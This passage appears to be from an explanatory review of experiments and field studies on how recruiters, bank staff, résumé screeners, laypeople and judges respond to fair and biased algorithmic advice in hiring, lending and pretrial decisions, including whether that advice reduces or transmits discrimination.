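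The officers answered in May and early June 2021, a few months after the childcare scandal had brought down the government, and still gave the AI fairly high ratings. This suggests that the scandal had not made Dutch public employees distrust algorithms in general. If it affected the civil servants in study 3, it probably made them more alert to discrimination in particular, which would not show up in answers to a scenario about escape routes.

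People who trust advice more when it agrees with their own judgement are not necessarily biased. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the robbers took the motorway, and the AI is right 70% of the time when there are two possible routes. If the AI also recommends the motorway, there is a 90% chance that it is right. If it recommends the other route, that chance is 37%. An officer who reasoned perfectly would trust the AI much more when it agreed with them, and would go to the motorway in both cases.

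This defence depends on how good the officer's reasons are. Experience of how robbers escape is evidence about where these robbers went. In the teacher experiments, participants who more readily accepted a low prediction for a minority teacher had no comparable evidence about that teacher, and the evidence they did have contradicted the prediction.

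## Recruiters and bank staff in Italy and Germany advised by fair and discriminatory AI

The Dutch police officers and civil servants decided invented cases, so a poor choice harmed no one. In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran an experiment with real applicants, working AI models and small sums of money. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI, and whether they would override the recommendations of a fair one, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper. The same team gave a fuller account in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

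### Real applicants and two kinds of AI

The researchers recruited 528 people from the general population of Italy and Germany to act as applicants. As job applicants, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could, and averaged 61 correct sums. As loan applicants, they played a trust game in which each would receive 100 points, worth €4.30, and invest them in a project that returned 300. They then decided how much of the 300 points to repay the lender, and chose 108 on average.

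The researchers used these results to train models that predicted who would be in the top 30% on each task. The "generic" models used an applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and "interview score", which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. They strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers left gender and nationality out of the "fair" models, after first trying software that corrects for bias and struggling to protect both characteristics at the same time. This is a limited kind of fairness, because income, for example, may be a proxy for gender.

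The decision-makers were 1,411 professionals, about half from human resources and half from banking. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. In most pairs, the applicants differed in gender or nationality but not both. Each professional's pay depended on the performance of one applicant they had chosen. Recruiters earned four points for each sum the applicant got right, minus a wage of 100 points, and bank staff received whatever the borrower had repaid. Applicants earned a bonus only if a professional chose them.

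The generic AI might present a pair like this:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Man (++) | Woman (−−) |
| Age | 18–34 (+) | 35–54 (=) |
| Nationality | German (+) | Italian (−) |
| Education | Middle (=) | Low (=) |
| Income | High (++) | High (++) |
| Interview | Low (−) | Low (−) |
| **Overall grade** | **+** | **−** |

Grades ran from −− to ++, so applicant A is two levels ahead. The fair AI did not grade gender or nationality. The researchers told professionals with the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told those with the fair AI that relying on it would prevent discrimination.

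### Choices without AI

Before seeing any applicants, the professionals said how important each characteristic was to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The correlation between being Italian and preferring Italians was 0.77.

To find out whether these preferences affected decisions, the researchers ran a regression on the professionals' choices. It estimates how much each difference between the two applicants in a pair changes an applicant's chance of selection when the other differences stay the same. Two identical applicants would each have a 50% chance.

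Without AI, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical man. The regression estimates imply that German professionals would choose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals would do so about 51% of the time. In-group favouritism is the most likely reason for the seven-point difference, since a stereotype shared by both nationalities would have affected both sets of choices equally. But this favouritism was much weaker in the choices than in the stated preferences, and Italians barely favoured their own group.

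The advantage for women is harder to explain. It came from the recruiters, who had tended to say they preferred men, while bank staff showed no clear gender gap. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the choices as consistent with the stated preferences, but this does not hold for gender. Some recruiters may have guessed what the study was about, since so many of the pairs consisted of a man and a woman.

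### How much the advice counted

Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Someone who followed the AI in 10% of choices and picked at random in the other 90% would get the same result (10% + 45% = 55%). The average could also come from a larger group who followed the advice and a smaller group who deliberately went against it.

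Ignoring the AI cost the professionals money:

| | Average result of chosen applicants | Average result of applicants the AI preferred | Extra pay from following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters, generic AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums | €0.84 |
| Recruiters, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums | €0.22 |
| Bank staff, generic AI | 109.8 points | 119.8 points | €0.43 |
| Bank staff, fair AI | 107.2 points | 114.9 points | €0.33 |

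Professionals without AI did no better than chance, and having an AI did not improve their results. The models might be less useful with new applicants because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people and did not test them on a separate group.

The researchers had predicted that professionals would follow the fair AI more often than the generic one, but they found no difference. The professionals also rated the two systems as equally fair. Many participants in the earlier German hiring experiment had missed the bias, but here the researchers had told the professionals which system might discriminate.

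This evidence is weaker than it seems, because neither AI had much influence. If a quarter of the pairs carried the strongest recommendation, the margin of error for the difference in influence between the two systems would be about four percentage points, nearly as large as the influence itself.

Different descriptions of the same result can also give different impressions. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an article from the Commission team behind the study, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that overseers were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who saw only the second could easily think that recruiters did whatever the system recommended.

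### How mostly ignored advice can change who succeeds

Advice that people usually ignore can still put a group at a disadvantage. Suppose recruiters make 1,000 choices between an Italian and an equally qualified German, and that without AI they would choose each 500 times. An AI then recommends the German every time, and recruiters follow it in only 100 of the choices. They split the other 900 evenly, so the final count is 550 Germans and 450 Italians. An employer who saw that its recruiters ignored the AI nine times out of ten might wrongly conclude that the AI's bias did not matter.

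Something similar seems to have happened with the generic AI, which moved choices against Italians. In one analysis, the change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they chose alone. That would mean the AI led people to disadvantage their own group. But elsewhere in the 2025 report, the researchers write that the AI influenced Germans more than Italians, so it is unclear which group it affected more.

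According to the conference paper, the generic AI turned the advantage for women into a disadvantage. In the more detailed 2025 analysis, however, the AI's gender grades had only a marginal influence, and the reversal was clearest among male professionals. Nationality grades had more effect, which is surprising because the generic AI gave much more weight to gender. The professionals may have accepted a preference for Germans more readily because 60% of them had stated that preference themselves, while only 51% had stated a preference for men.

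With the fair AI, the advantage for women disappeared. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to the AI not mentioning gender. That is plausible, since the omission suggested to professionals that gender was irrelevant and may have turned their attention to other characteristics. But the conference paper analysed each group separately, so it did not directly test whether the gap had changed.

The fair AI did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians. Leaving nationality out of a model stops the model from adding to an overseer's bias, but gives the overseer no reason to correct that bias. When the AI gives an Italian and a German the same grade, an overseer who always picks the German discriminates without overruling the AI.

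### Personal preferences and a more precise bias

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair AI could make discrimination worse. The idea, which comes from the economist T. A. Khan, is that accurate advice can remove errors that would have given members of the disfavoured group a chance. Suppose a recruiter will hire a woman only if she seems at least two points better than the man. The woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6. If an accurate AI reveals this, the recruiter hires the man. Without AI, the recruiter has to guess, and might hire the woman after misjudging her as an 8 and the man as a 5.

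The experiment showed no sign of this. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. But this was a weak test, because Khan's argument applies to people who use the AI to judge quality more accurately, and these professionals hardly used it.

The same finding complicates the researchers' conclusion that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched them. Suppose the strongest recommendation adds five percentage points to any applicant's chance, and a German recruiter's bias takes six points from an Italian's. The recruiter would follow the recommendation 61% of the time when it favoured a German but only 49% of the time when it favoured an Italian. Because of this bias, the recruiter would reject some of the AI's good advice about Italians.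 But the advice would have added five points in both cases, so the difference would come from ordinary discrimination rather than selective adherence.

### Whether this was algorithm aversion

In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. They argue that most professionals would have earned more by following either AI than they did from their own choices, yet mostly did not follow it. This fits the usual definition of algorithm aversion.

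But the professionals gave little weight to any of the information. They had rated the interview among the most important characteristics, yet without AI, an interview score one step higher raised an applicant's chance by only about three percentage points. Being two grades ahead in the AI's assessment raised it by about five points, nearly as much as two steps in the interview score. In the main regression, the applicants' characteristics and how they compared with the professional's own explained only about 3% of the variation in choices. This looks more like people choosing almost at random in an unfamiliar task than like distrust of algorithms.

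The professionals also had little reason to think harder. Following the AI was worth less than €1 to them, and they received no feedback that might have shown them the AI was good. AI advice may have much more influence in other settings. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, for example, describes an American experiment with résumés in which people's decisions mirrored the AI's bias.

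It is also hard to decide what counts as a mistake. The generic AI predicted better than the fair one, but it discriminated. A recruiter who rejected its advice to hire a man over a similar woman may have lost money through algorithm aversion, but may also have done what human oversight is supposed to do. Measures of appropriate reliance require advice to be either right or wrong, and here it could predict performance correctly and still be unfair.

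The warning about discrimination gave professionals a good reason to discount the generic AI, but it cannot explain why they made so little use of the fair one. Most workplaces would not provide such a warning, so the experiment provides little evidence about overseers who do not know that their system discriminates.

The results do not rule out automation bias either. The generic AI may have led some Italian professionals to reject Italians they would otherwise have chosen, which would mean they followed discriminatory advice despite a warning. The researchers could not identify these people because the professionals did not give an answer before seeing the AI's grades.

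### Putting the company first

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals and asked them to repeat part of the task while thinking aloud. Participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their employer's strategy. One German finance professional asked whose perspective he was supposed to take, and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

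Most participants did not know whether their employer had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI systems. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They thought people were better than AI at judging "soft" qualities, such as how an applicant came across in an interview. That may be true, but the researchers point out that interviews also leave a lot of room for bias.

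These interviews do not explain the experiment's results very well. Someone who cared only about the company's profit should have followed the generic AI, which found the best-performing applicants, but few people did so consistently. The professionals may not have realised how good its advice was, and they had no real employer to please. The 13 interviewees were also volunteers describing what they would do, and a very small share of the 1,411.

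The interviews are more useful as a warning about real workplaces, where a manager may have chosen the AI and expect staff to use it. The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to overrule them, but a recruiter who believes the company wants the AI's ranking may never do so. In that case, training recruiters to recognise discrimination would achieve little unless the employer also made clear that they should act on it.

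## Résumé screening with biased advice, in an experiment and at a Danish job portal

The recruiters and bank staff in Italy and Germany mostly ignored their AI, but people screening résumés in an American experiment favoured the same racial group as the AI in up to 90% of decisions (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025, *No Thoughts Just AI*). At a Danish job portal, however, recruiters who reviewed an AI's suggestions contacted a more even mix of men and women than the AI alone would have.

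### Choosing three of five candidates

Wilson and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks, and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. The decisions covered 16 occupations, eight of them well-paid and high-status, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and eight low-paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three for interview. Two of the men were White, and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Their names and membership of student or heritage associations indicated their race. ChatGPT wrote several work histories for each job, and the researchers used the four that separate raters judged most similar in quality. The fifth man had experience for a different job and was clearly unqualified.

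Anyone who avoided the unqualified man therefore had to choose two men from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers recorded which group got two places.

Participants made their first decision without advice. In the next three, a green tick or red cross showed whether an AI recommended each man. For one of these decisions, the advice was neutral and recommended one man from each group. For another, it was severely biased and recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. For the remaining decision, it was moderately biased. The researchers had set the recommendations in advance, so no AI was producing them during the experiment.

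The researchers based the moderate bias on results from three language models that rank résumés by how closely each one matches a job description. When the models ranked versions of the same résumés with different names, those with White men's names took about 74% of the top places for high-status jobs and 77% for low-status jobs. They also reversed these rates to simulate a moderate bias against White men.

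There is some evidence of such a reversal. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used about 6,000 real job advertisements to test 14 language models on pairs of applicants who were identical except for their names. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted applicants with typically White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. The later models either showed no clear difference or favoured applicants with typically Black names, by up to 3.0 points.

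These differences are much smaller than those in the résumé experiment, partly because the models did different tasks. When a model ranks nearly identical résumés, a tiny bonus for White names can give White men most of the top places, even if almost all the candidates would pass a yes-or-no test.

Racial disparities also appear in hiring systems that employers use. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million applications to 150 employers. Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, reports that the study found "clear racial disparities". Disparities among real applicants are harder to interpret than the results of changing the name on a résumé, because real applicants may differ in other ways.

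### How closely people followed the advice

The table shows how often White men got two of the three places. The figures for participants are estimates from a statistical model.

| AI's advice | High-status jobs: AI favoured White men | High-status jobs: participants did | Low-status jobs: AI favoured White men | Low-status jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
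| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White men | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White men | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White men | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against White men | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without advice, participants chose White and non-White men about equally often. For low-status jobs, the difference between 41% without advice and 54% with neutral advice was not statistically significant. With biased advice, participants' choices moved strongly towards the group the AI favoured.

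When severe advice favoured White men for a high-status job, each White man had about a 95% chance of an interview, and each qualified man from the other group had about a 55% chance. Without advice, all four had about a 75% chance. The 90% figure is therefore not White men's share of the interviews. Participants had to choose three men, which prevented a larger gap because even someone who accepted both recommendations had to add a man the AI had rejected.

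The participants were members of the public, though many had some experience of hiring or managing people, and the 90% figure comes from the most extreme advice. Norton (2026) calls them recruiters in the headline, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

Even so, the advice had far more influence than in the European experiment. Someone who followed it in 80% of decisions and chose at random in the rest would side with the AI 90% of the time. For the European professionals, the figure equivalent to that 80% was 10%. The professionals had more differences between applicants to consider, whereas the American participants saw four similar résumés and a simple tick or cross, so the advice was the easiest way to tell the men apart.

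### What equal qualifications mean

The four men were about equally qualified, so following the AI did not lead participants to choose weaker candidates. The experiment shows that an AI's racial bias can carry over into human decisions, but not that it makes those decisions less accurate. Relative self-reliance does not apply here because no choice among the four was wrong.

It is also debatable whether this was automation bias, because the résumés gave participants little reason to reject either of the men the AI recommended. Using the AI to break a tie is reasonable for someone who thinks its advice may contain useful information.

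The unfairness was also hard to see in a single decision. An AI that recommended two of the four qualified men at random would choose two of the same racial group one time in three. Each participant saw the severely biased advice only once, so a recommendation of two White men could easily have looked like a coincidence. An employer with records of hundreds of decisions would be much more likely to notice the pattern.

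Wilson's interpretation is less forgiving. In a 2025 University of Washington press release, she said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." That may be true, but people can accept a recommendation without realising that it is biased. To test whether people knowingly accept bias or don't notice it, researchers could show participants the AI's record over many jobs before they decide.

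The experiment also can't show whether people would follow biased advice when it meant passing over a better candidate. The only clearly worse candidate was the unqualified man, and the AI never recommended him. If the AI had recommended two weak White candidates over two strong Black ones, more participants might have rejected its advice.

The four men's qualifications were also only approximately equal. On average, about five people had rated each work history, and the ratings for home health aides still differed considerably. These differences are unlikely to explain the main result, because choices moved towards whichever group the AI favoured.

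### Stereotypes and opinions of the AI

On average, participants in the experiment showed no sign of following advice more often when it matched a stereotype. For high-status jobs, they sided with severe advice 90% of the time when it favoured White men and 91% when it favoured the other group. For low-status jobs, the figures were 85% and 86%.

On average, participants associated high status more with White people than with Black, Asian or Hispanic people. But neither these associations nor their stated beliefs clearly helped to predict their choices. Wilson and colleagues did not include participants' own race in their main or exploratory analysis, so the results do not show whether people followed advice more readily when it favoured their own group.

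Other evidence suggests that people may weigh AI advice differently depending on the candidate's group. In *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?*, Getahun, Shank and colleagues (2025) found that high AI scores raised people's ratings of job candidates, but more for men than for women. They describe these findings as preliminary. Ratings can reveal small differences in the AI's influence that a choice between similar candidates would hide.

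About half the participants in the résumé experiment called the AI's advice good, and only 8% called it poor. Those who rated its quality or importance highly tended to make more biased decisions.

However, people with a low opinion of the AI could still be influenced by it. Participants who said its advice was unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4% when severely biased advice matched racial stereotypes, but by 49% when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that these people recognised the familiar kind of bias more easily. That is possible, but the comparison involves few people, since only about 15% of participants gave this rating and roughly half of them saw each kind of advice. They also gave the rating after making their decisions, so some may have called the advice unimportant because they had resisted it.

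### Taking an implicit association test first

An implicit association test measures how quickly people link two ideas. Here, participants used two keys to sort faces or surnames by race, and words such as "capable" and "incapable" by status. If people sort faster when White faces share a key with high-status words than when they share one with low-status words, psychologists treat this as a sign that they unconsciously associate White people with high status. Some employers use these tests in training on unconscious bias.

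About half the participants took the test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards. Taking it first made participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes. They chose Black and Hispanic men more often for high-status jobs. When choosing between White and Asian men, they chose Asian men less often for low-status jobs.

This is promising for a five-minute task, but the evidence is weaker than the 13% figure suggests. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs (p = 0.006), but no difference between particular pairs of conditions was statistically significant. The University of Washington simplified these results in its press release to the claim that bias "dropped 13%".

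The results also do not show that the test helped people resist the AI. If it had, its effect should have been larger with biased advice than with neutral advice or none. The researchers found no significant difference of that kind, although the experiment could have missed one. A simpler explanation is that the test reminded participants of racial stereotypes and made them favour candidates who went against those stereotypes, whatever the AI recommended.

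That could help when an AI favours White men for senior jobs. But when an AI favours Black men, as some of the newer models tested by Gao and colleagues did slightly, a reviewer who has just taken the test might add to the AI's bias. Participants chose candidates soon after the test, so it is also unclear how long the effect would last for a recruiter who screens résumés every day but might take the test only once a year.

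### Recruiters at Jobindex

The Danish evidence comes from recruiters doing their normal work. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

Jobindex recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs to find candidates for employers' vacancies, and they usually contact 15 to 25 people about each job. Since 2023, an AI system has suggested 100 candidates before the recruiters start searching. They can review the suggestions and then search for more people, or ignore the suggestions and search right away. Recruiters reviewed the suggestions for 37,070 jobs and ignored them for 21,695.

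Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from recruiters. To study gender balance, Kaya and Bogers used the gender that some people had given when they registered and inferred the gender of others from their first names. Gender remained unknown for about 23% of CVs. The same trends appeared when they used only self-reported gender.

Their measure was conditional demographic parity, which means that women and men in a given pool have the same chance of selection. They expressed it as a ratio:

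Parity ratio = share of women in the pool who are selected ÷ share of men in the pool who are selected

Suppose the pool contains 800 women and 1,000 men, and a recruiter contacts 16 of the women and 25 of the men. That is 2% of the women and 2.5% of the men, so the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that women and men are equally likely to be contacted, and a ratio below 1 means that women are less likely to be.

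| Who chose the candidates | Jobs | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters alone, ignoring the AI's suggestions | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's suggestions | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters searching after that review | 37,070 | 0.876 |
| Review and later search combined | 37,070 | 0.854 |

The figure for AI alone is hypothetical. It assumes that Jobindex had contacted the AI's top suggestions for each job, up to the number of people the recruiter actually contacted.

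Recruiters produced the most balanced lists when they searched after reviewing the AI's suggestions. The differences are modest in practice. With equal numbers of women and men in the database, a typical list of 23 people would include about 9.5 women if the AI chose alone, 10.3 if recruiters worked alone, and 10.7 if recruiters searched after reviewing the AI's suggestions.

### How recruiters corrected a gap they could not see

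The best evidence of correction comes from the jobs for which recruiters reviewed the AI's suggestions. For those jobs, the AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710, and the suggested candidates whom recruiters chose to contact had a ratio of 0.791. Differences between jobs cannot explain this improvement because both figures cover the same jobs. Careless or random rejection cannot explain it either, because the AI's full list of 100 candidates was even less balanced, at 0.659.

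Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for a more diverse list, consciously or not. This would have been difficult with names and photographs hidden, though a person's work history can hint at their gender. The recruiters may instead have judged candidates by somewhat different criteria from the AI's. The AI may have learned old preferences from the period when recruiters could see names and photographs. If so, recruiters who looked only for relevant experience could have reduced the gender gap without noticing.

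Balance also improved as recruiters looked more closely. Among the AI's suggestions, the ratio rose from 0.650 for people whose summaries recruiters saw to 0.743 for those whose full CVs they opened and 0.791 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers take this as a sign that more careful consideration leads to fairer choices. The pattern fits that explanation, but recruiters also chose whom to examine closely, so careful reading may not have caused the improvement.

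There is little sign that greater balance made the lists less useful. Jobs with more balanced lists had a very slightly higher share of positive replies from candidates. But a candidate who is interested in a job isn't necessarily the best person for it.

The ratios are also limited because the pool in the main analysis was every CV online that month, not just those of people qualified for each job. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians, for example, the ratio could be low simply because most electricians are men.

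A separate analysis compared people within the same job category and still found large differences between women and men. Women were less likely than men to be contacted in about 85% of the 87 categories. The average ratio was 0.59 for electricians, 0.73 in childcare, even though most candidates there were women, and 2.43 for medical secretaries. Opposite gaps in different occupations can therefore produce an overall ratio close to 1, and the recruiters had clearly not removed all of these gaps.

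### Whether the AI improved recruiters' own searches

Kaya and Bogers make the bolder claim that the combination of recruiters and AI is "more than the sum of its parts". They argue that seeing the suggestions led recruiters to find a more balanced set of candidates in their own later searches. These searches had a ratio of 0.876 when recruiters had reviewed the suggestions, compared with 0.813 when they had ignored them.

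This comparison is much weaker because the recruiters decided when to use the AI, often based on the job's industry and how difficult the job seemed. They may therefore have used it for jobs where women were easier to find.

The AI produced a list for every job, which allows a rough check of whether the reviewed jobs already differed from the others. Its top suggestions had a ratio of 0.699 across all jobs and 0.710 for the jobs that recruiters reviewed, which implies about 0.68 for the jobs where they ignored it. The same calculation for the full lists of 100 gives about 0.66 for reviewed jobs and 0.61 for the others. The AI's lists thus seem to have been more balanced for reviewed jobs, by about 0.03 to 0.05, even before a recruiter did anything.

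That is about the same size as the advantage of the combined process over recruiters working alone, which is 0.041 according to the ratios in the table. (The paper's text gives it as 0.063, but that figure is the advantage of the later searches alone.) Differences between the jobs could therefore explain most or all of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters and AI. Jobindex could test this by hiding the suggestions for a random half of jobs.

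Kaya and Bogers also found that the lists for the reviewed jobs became more balanced over the 27 months, and they suggest that recruiters were learning to use the AI. But the AI's top suggestions also became more balanced, although Jobindex never retrained the system during that time. Kaya and Bogers note, when discussing the AI's results, that the mix of people in the database may have changed.

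### Why bias passed through in one case and shrank in the other

The two studies contrast partly because they used different baselines. Wilson and colleagues mainly compared assisted choices with the even choices people made alone, so any movement towards the AI's choices counted as bias passed on to people. Kaya and Bogers compared recruiters' choices with those of a biased AI, so any movement away from the AI's choices counted as a correction.

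Both groups of overseers made choices that fell between the AI's choices and the ones they made without it. The American participants' choices were very close to the AI's. The Danish recruiters' choices were about halfway between. Their picks from the AI's suggestions had a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.710 for the AI's top suggestions and 0.876 for the recruiters' own searches on the same jobs. Some of the AI's bias therefore carried over into the recruiters' picks at Jobindex as well.

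The recruiters probably followed the AI's advice less closely because they had better reasons to disagree with it. Real candidates differ in experience and skills, and the recruiters could judge those differences. The American participants were choosing between men whom the researchers had deliberately made hard to tell apart.

The recruiters could also choose people the AI hadn't suggested. If it suggested too few suitable women, they could find more in the database, even without knowing anyone's gender. Judging by the ratios, only about a quarter of the people they contacted for reviewed jobs came from the AI's suggestions. The participants in the experiment had nowhere else to look and could reject a recommended man only by choosing someone very similar.

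Hiding gender may have helped too, because recruiters who favoured men could not easily act on that preference. But hiding gender does not explain the whole contrast, since the American participants could see race and still chose evenly without advice. The studies differed in too many other ways to show which condition mattered most. One tested race and the other gender, and the Danish recruiters were professionals who saw how candidates responded.

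Human review improves balance only if the reviewers are less biased than the AI, which is not always the case. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), which reports a field experiment on job interviews, found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments but not in the AI's. In an experiment reported in *From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026), 238 human-resources professionals chose disabled candidates 34% of the time in complex decisions, when 50% would have been neutral. An AI that directed attention to job-related skills raised the selection of disabled candidates, sometimes above the neutral level. Reviewers like these could make fairer decisions if they were open to an AI's influence.

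A balanced list of contacts may also fail to produce balanced hiring, and Jobindex does not know which of its candidates got jobs. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) show in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* that even a shortlist with equal numbers of women and men need not lead to more diverse hires. The benefit is smaller when the hiring manager uses criteria similar to the algorithm's. For example, if an algorithm ranks candidates by years of unbroken employment and an employer adds women to balance the shortlist, a manager who also values unbroken employment may reject those women.

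The correction at Jobindex may also depend on how much time recruiters have. The company tells them to spend less time on each job during busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this could explain why gender balance varied from month to month. If they are right, an employer that introduces AI suggestions and then gives recruiters less time for each vacancy could lose much of the benefit of human review.

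## Judges and algorithmic risk scores

Before deciding whether to jail someone, American judges often see an algorithm's estimate, usually a risk score that ranks people by how likely they are to miss a court date or commit another offence. Pretrial scores help judges set the terms of an arrested person's release, and sentencing scores help them choose a punishment after a conviction. Because the judge makes the final decision, a score that treats two groups alike can still lead to unequal outcomes if judges depart from it more often for one group.

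### How a judge gets a score and departs from it

Most of these scores come from a checklist rather than AI in the modern sense. Kentucky has used algorithms since 1976 to assess defendants before trial, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes the version the state used from 2011 to 2013. A court officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about the defendant's criminal record, and added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then called a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and gave the risk level. The judge set bail within a few minutes.

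Albright distinguishes the prediction from the recommendation. A score can rank one person as riskier than another, but someone has to decide how much risk justifies jail. Kentucky's legislature made that decision in June 2011, when a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously done so in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14.

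Judges could easily depart from the recommendation. They only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

*Judging Risk*, a law review article, argues that the debate about whether risk scores are accurate or biased has neglected how judges use them. It also points out that inconsistent decisions can be a constitutional problem. A federal appeals court upheld a ruling against the cash-bail system in Harris County, Texas, partly because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

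### Laypeople who saw a score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people use a risk score differently depending on the defendant's race. In June 2018, they recruited 554 members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested or miss court if released before trial. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew the outcomes and could pay a bonus for accuracy.

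About 300 participants saw a risk score with each profile, and 250 did not. The score used five facts, such as age and number of past arrests, but left out race and gender, which the profiles included.

The researchers measured the score's influence with a version of the weight-of-advice metric that compares the two groups' average estimates instead of one person's first and final answers.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
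|---|---|---|
| Influence when the score was higher than the unaided estimate | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Final estimate above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Final estimate equal to the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Final estimate below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants, but higher scores influenced participants more when the defendant was Black. This resembles the selective adherence that Dutch citizens showed with predictions about teachers.

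A higher score raised the average risk estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a small difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The difference became significant when the researchers analysed every prediction separately, but that analysis probably overstates the certainty because each participant made 25 of the predictions.

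Race had no significant effect on participants' departures from the score once the researchers accounted for the defendant's age, charge and criminal record. Black defendants in the data had more past arrests, convictions and missed court dates on average. Participants tended to raise their estimates for people with such records, although the score already included those records. Someone who double-counts a criminal record in this way can widen a racial gap without thinking about race. However, race did help predict how strongly participants followed a higher score, so double-counting does not explain everything.

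Participants' departures from the score made predictions worse on average, so they were not, on the whole, correcting its mistakes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, people without the score averaged 0.756, people with it 0.786, and the score alone 0.807. Seeing the score closed about 59% of the gap between unaided people and the score for defendants of both races, so there is no sign that departures reduced accuracy more for Black defendants.

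These participants were not judges, and they only predicted risk. In a follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) note that many government decisions must balance risk against other goals. A more accurate prediction may therefore not lead a judge to a better decision.

### Who received the recommended leniency in Kentucky

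Albright used more than 130,000 Kentucky cases to study how real judges responded to a recommendation. Judges were already receiving risk levels, so a 2011 law changed the recommendation but not the prediction. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so Albright used them as a comparison group and subtracted the change in bail decisions for this group from the change for all other defendants. This method is called difference-in-differences.

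The recommendation made judges 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, an increase of about half. It had a similar effect for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges would have recognised these people as low-risk anyway, so the recommendation probably gave them no new information.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Kentucky elects its judges, and a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime could lose the next election. After 2011, the judge could say that the legislature had recommended the release. Deferring to advice for this reason isn't clearly automation bias, because the judge may doubt the advice and follow it to avoid blame, or may be deferring to the legislature rather than to an algorithm.

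Judges still often departed from the recommendation. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial by 37 percentage points. The actual increase was four points, from 63% to 67%. That increase may be smaller than Albright's estimate because some defendants who had to pay bail paid it and were released anyway.

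White defendants benefited more from the new law. The recommendation raised their chance of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points, compared with 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate was 10 points higher for white defendants.

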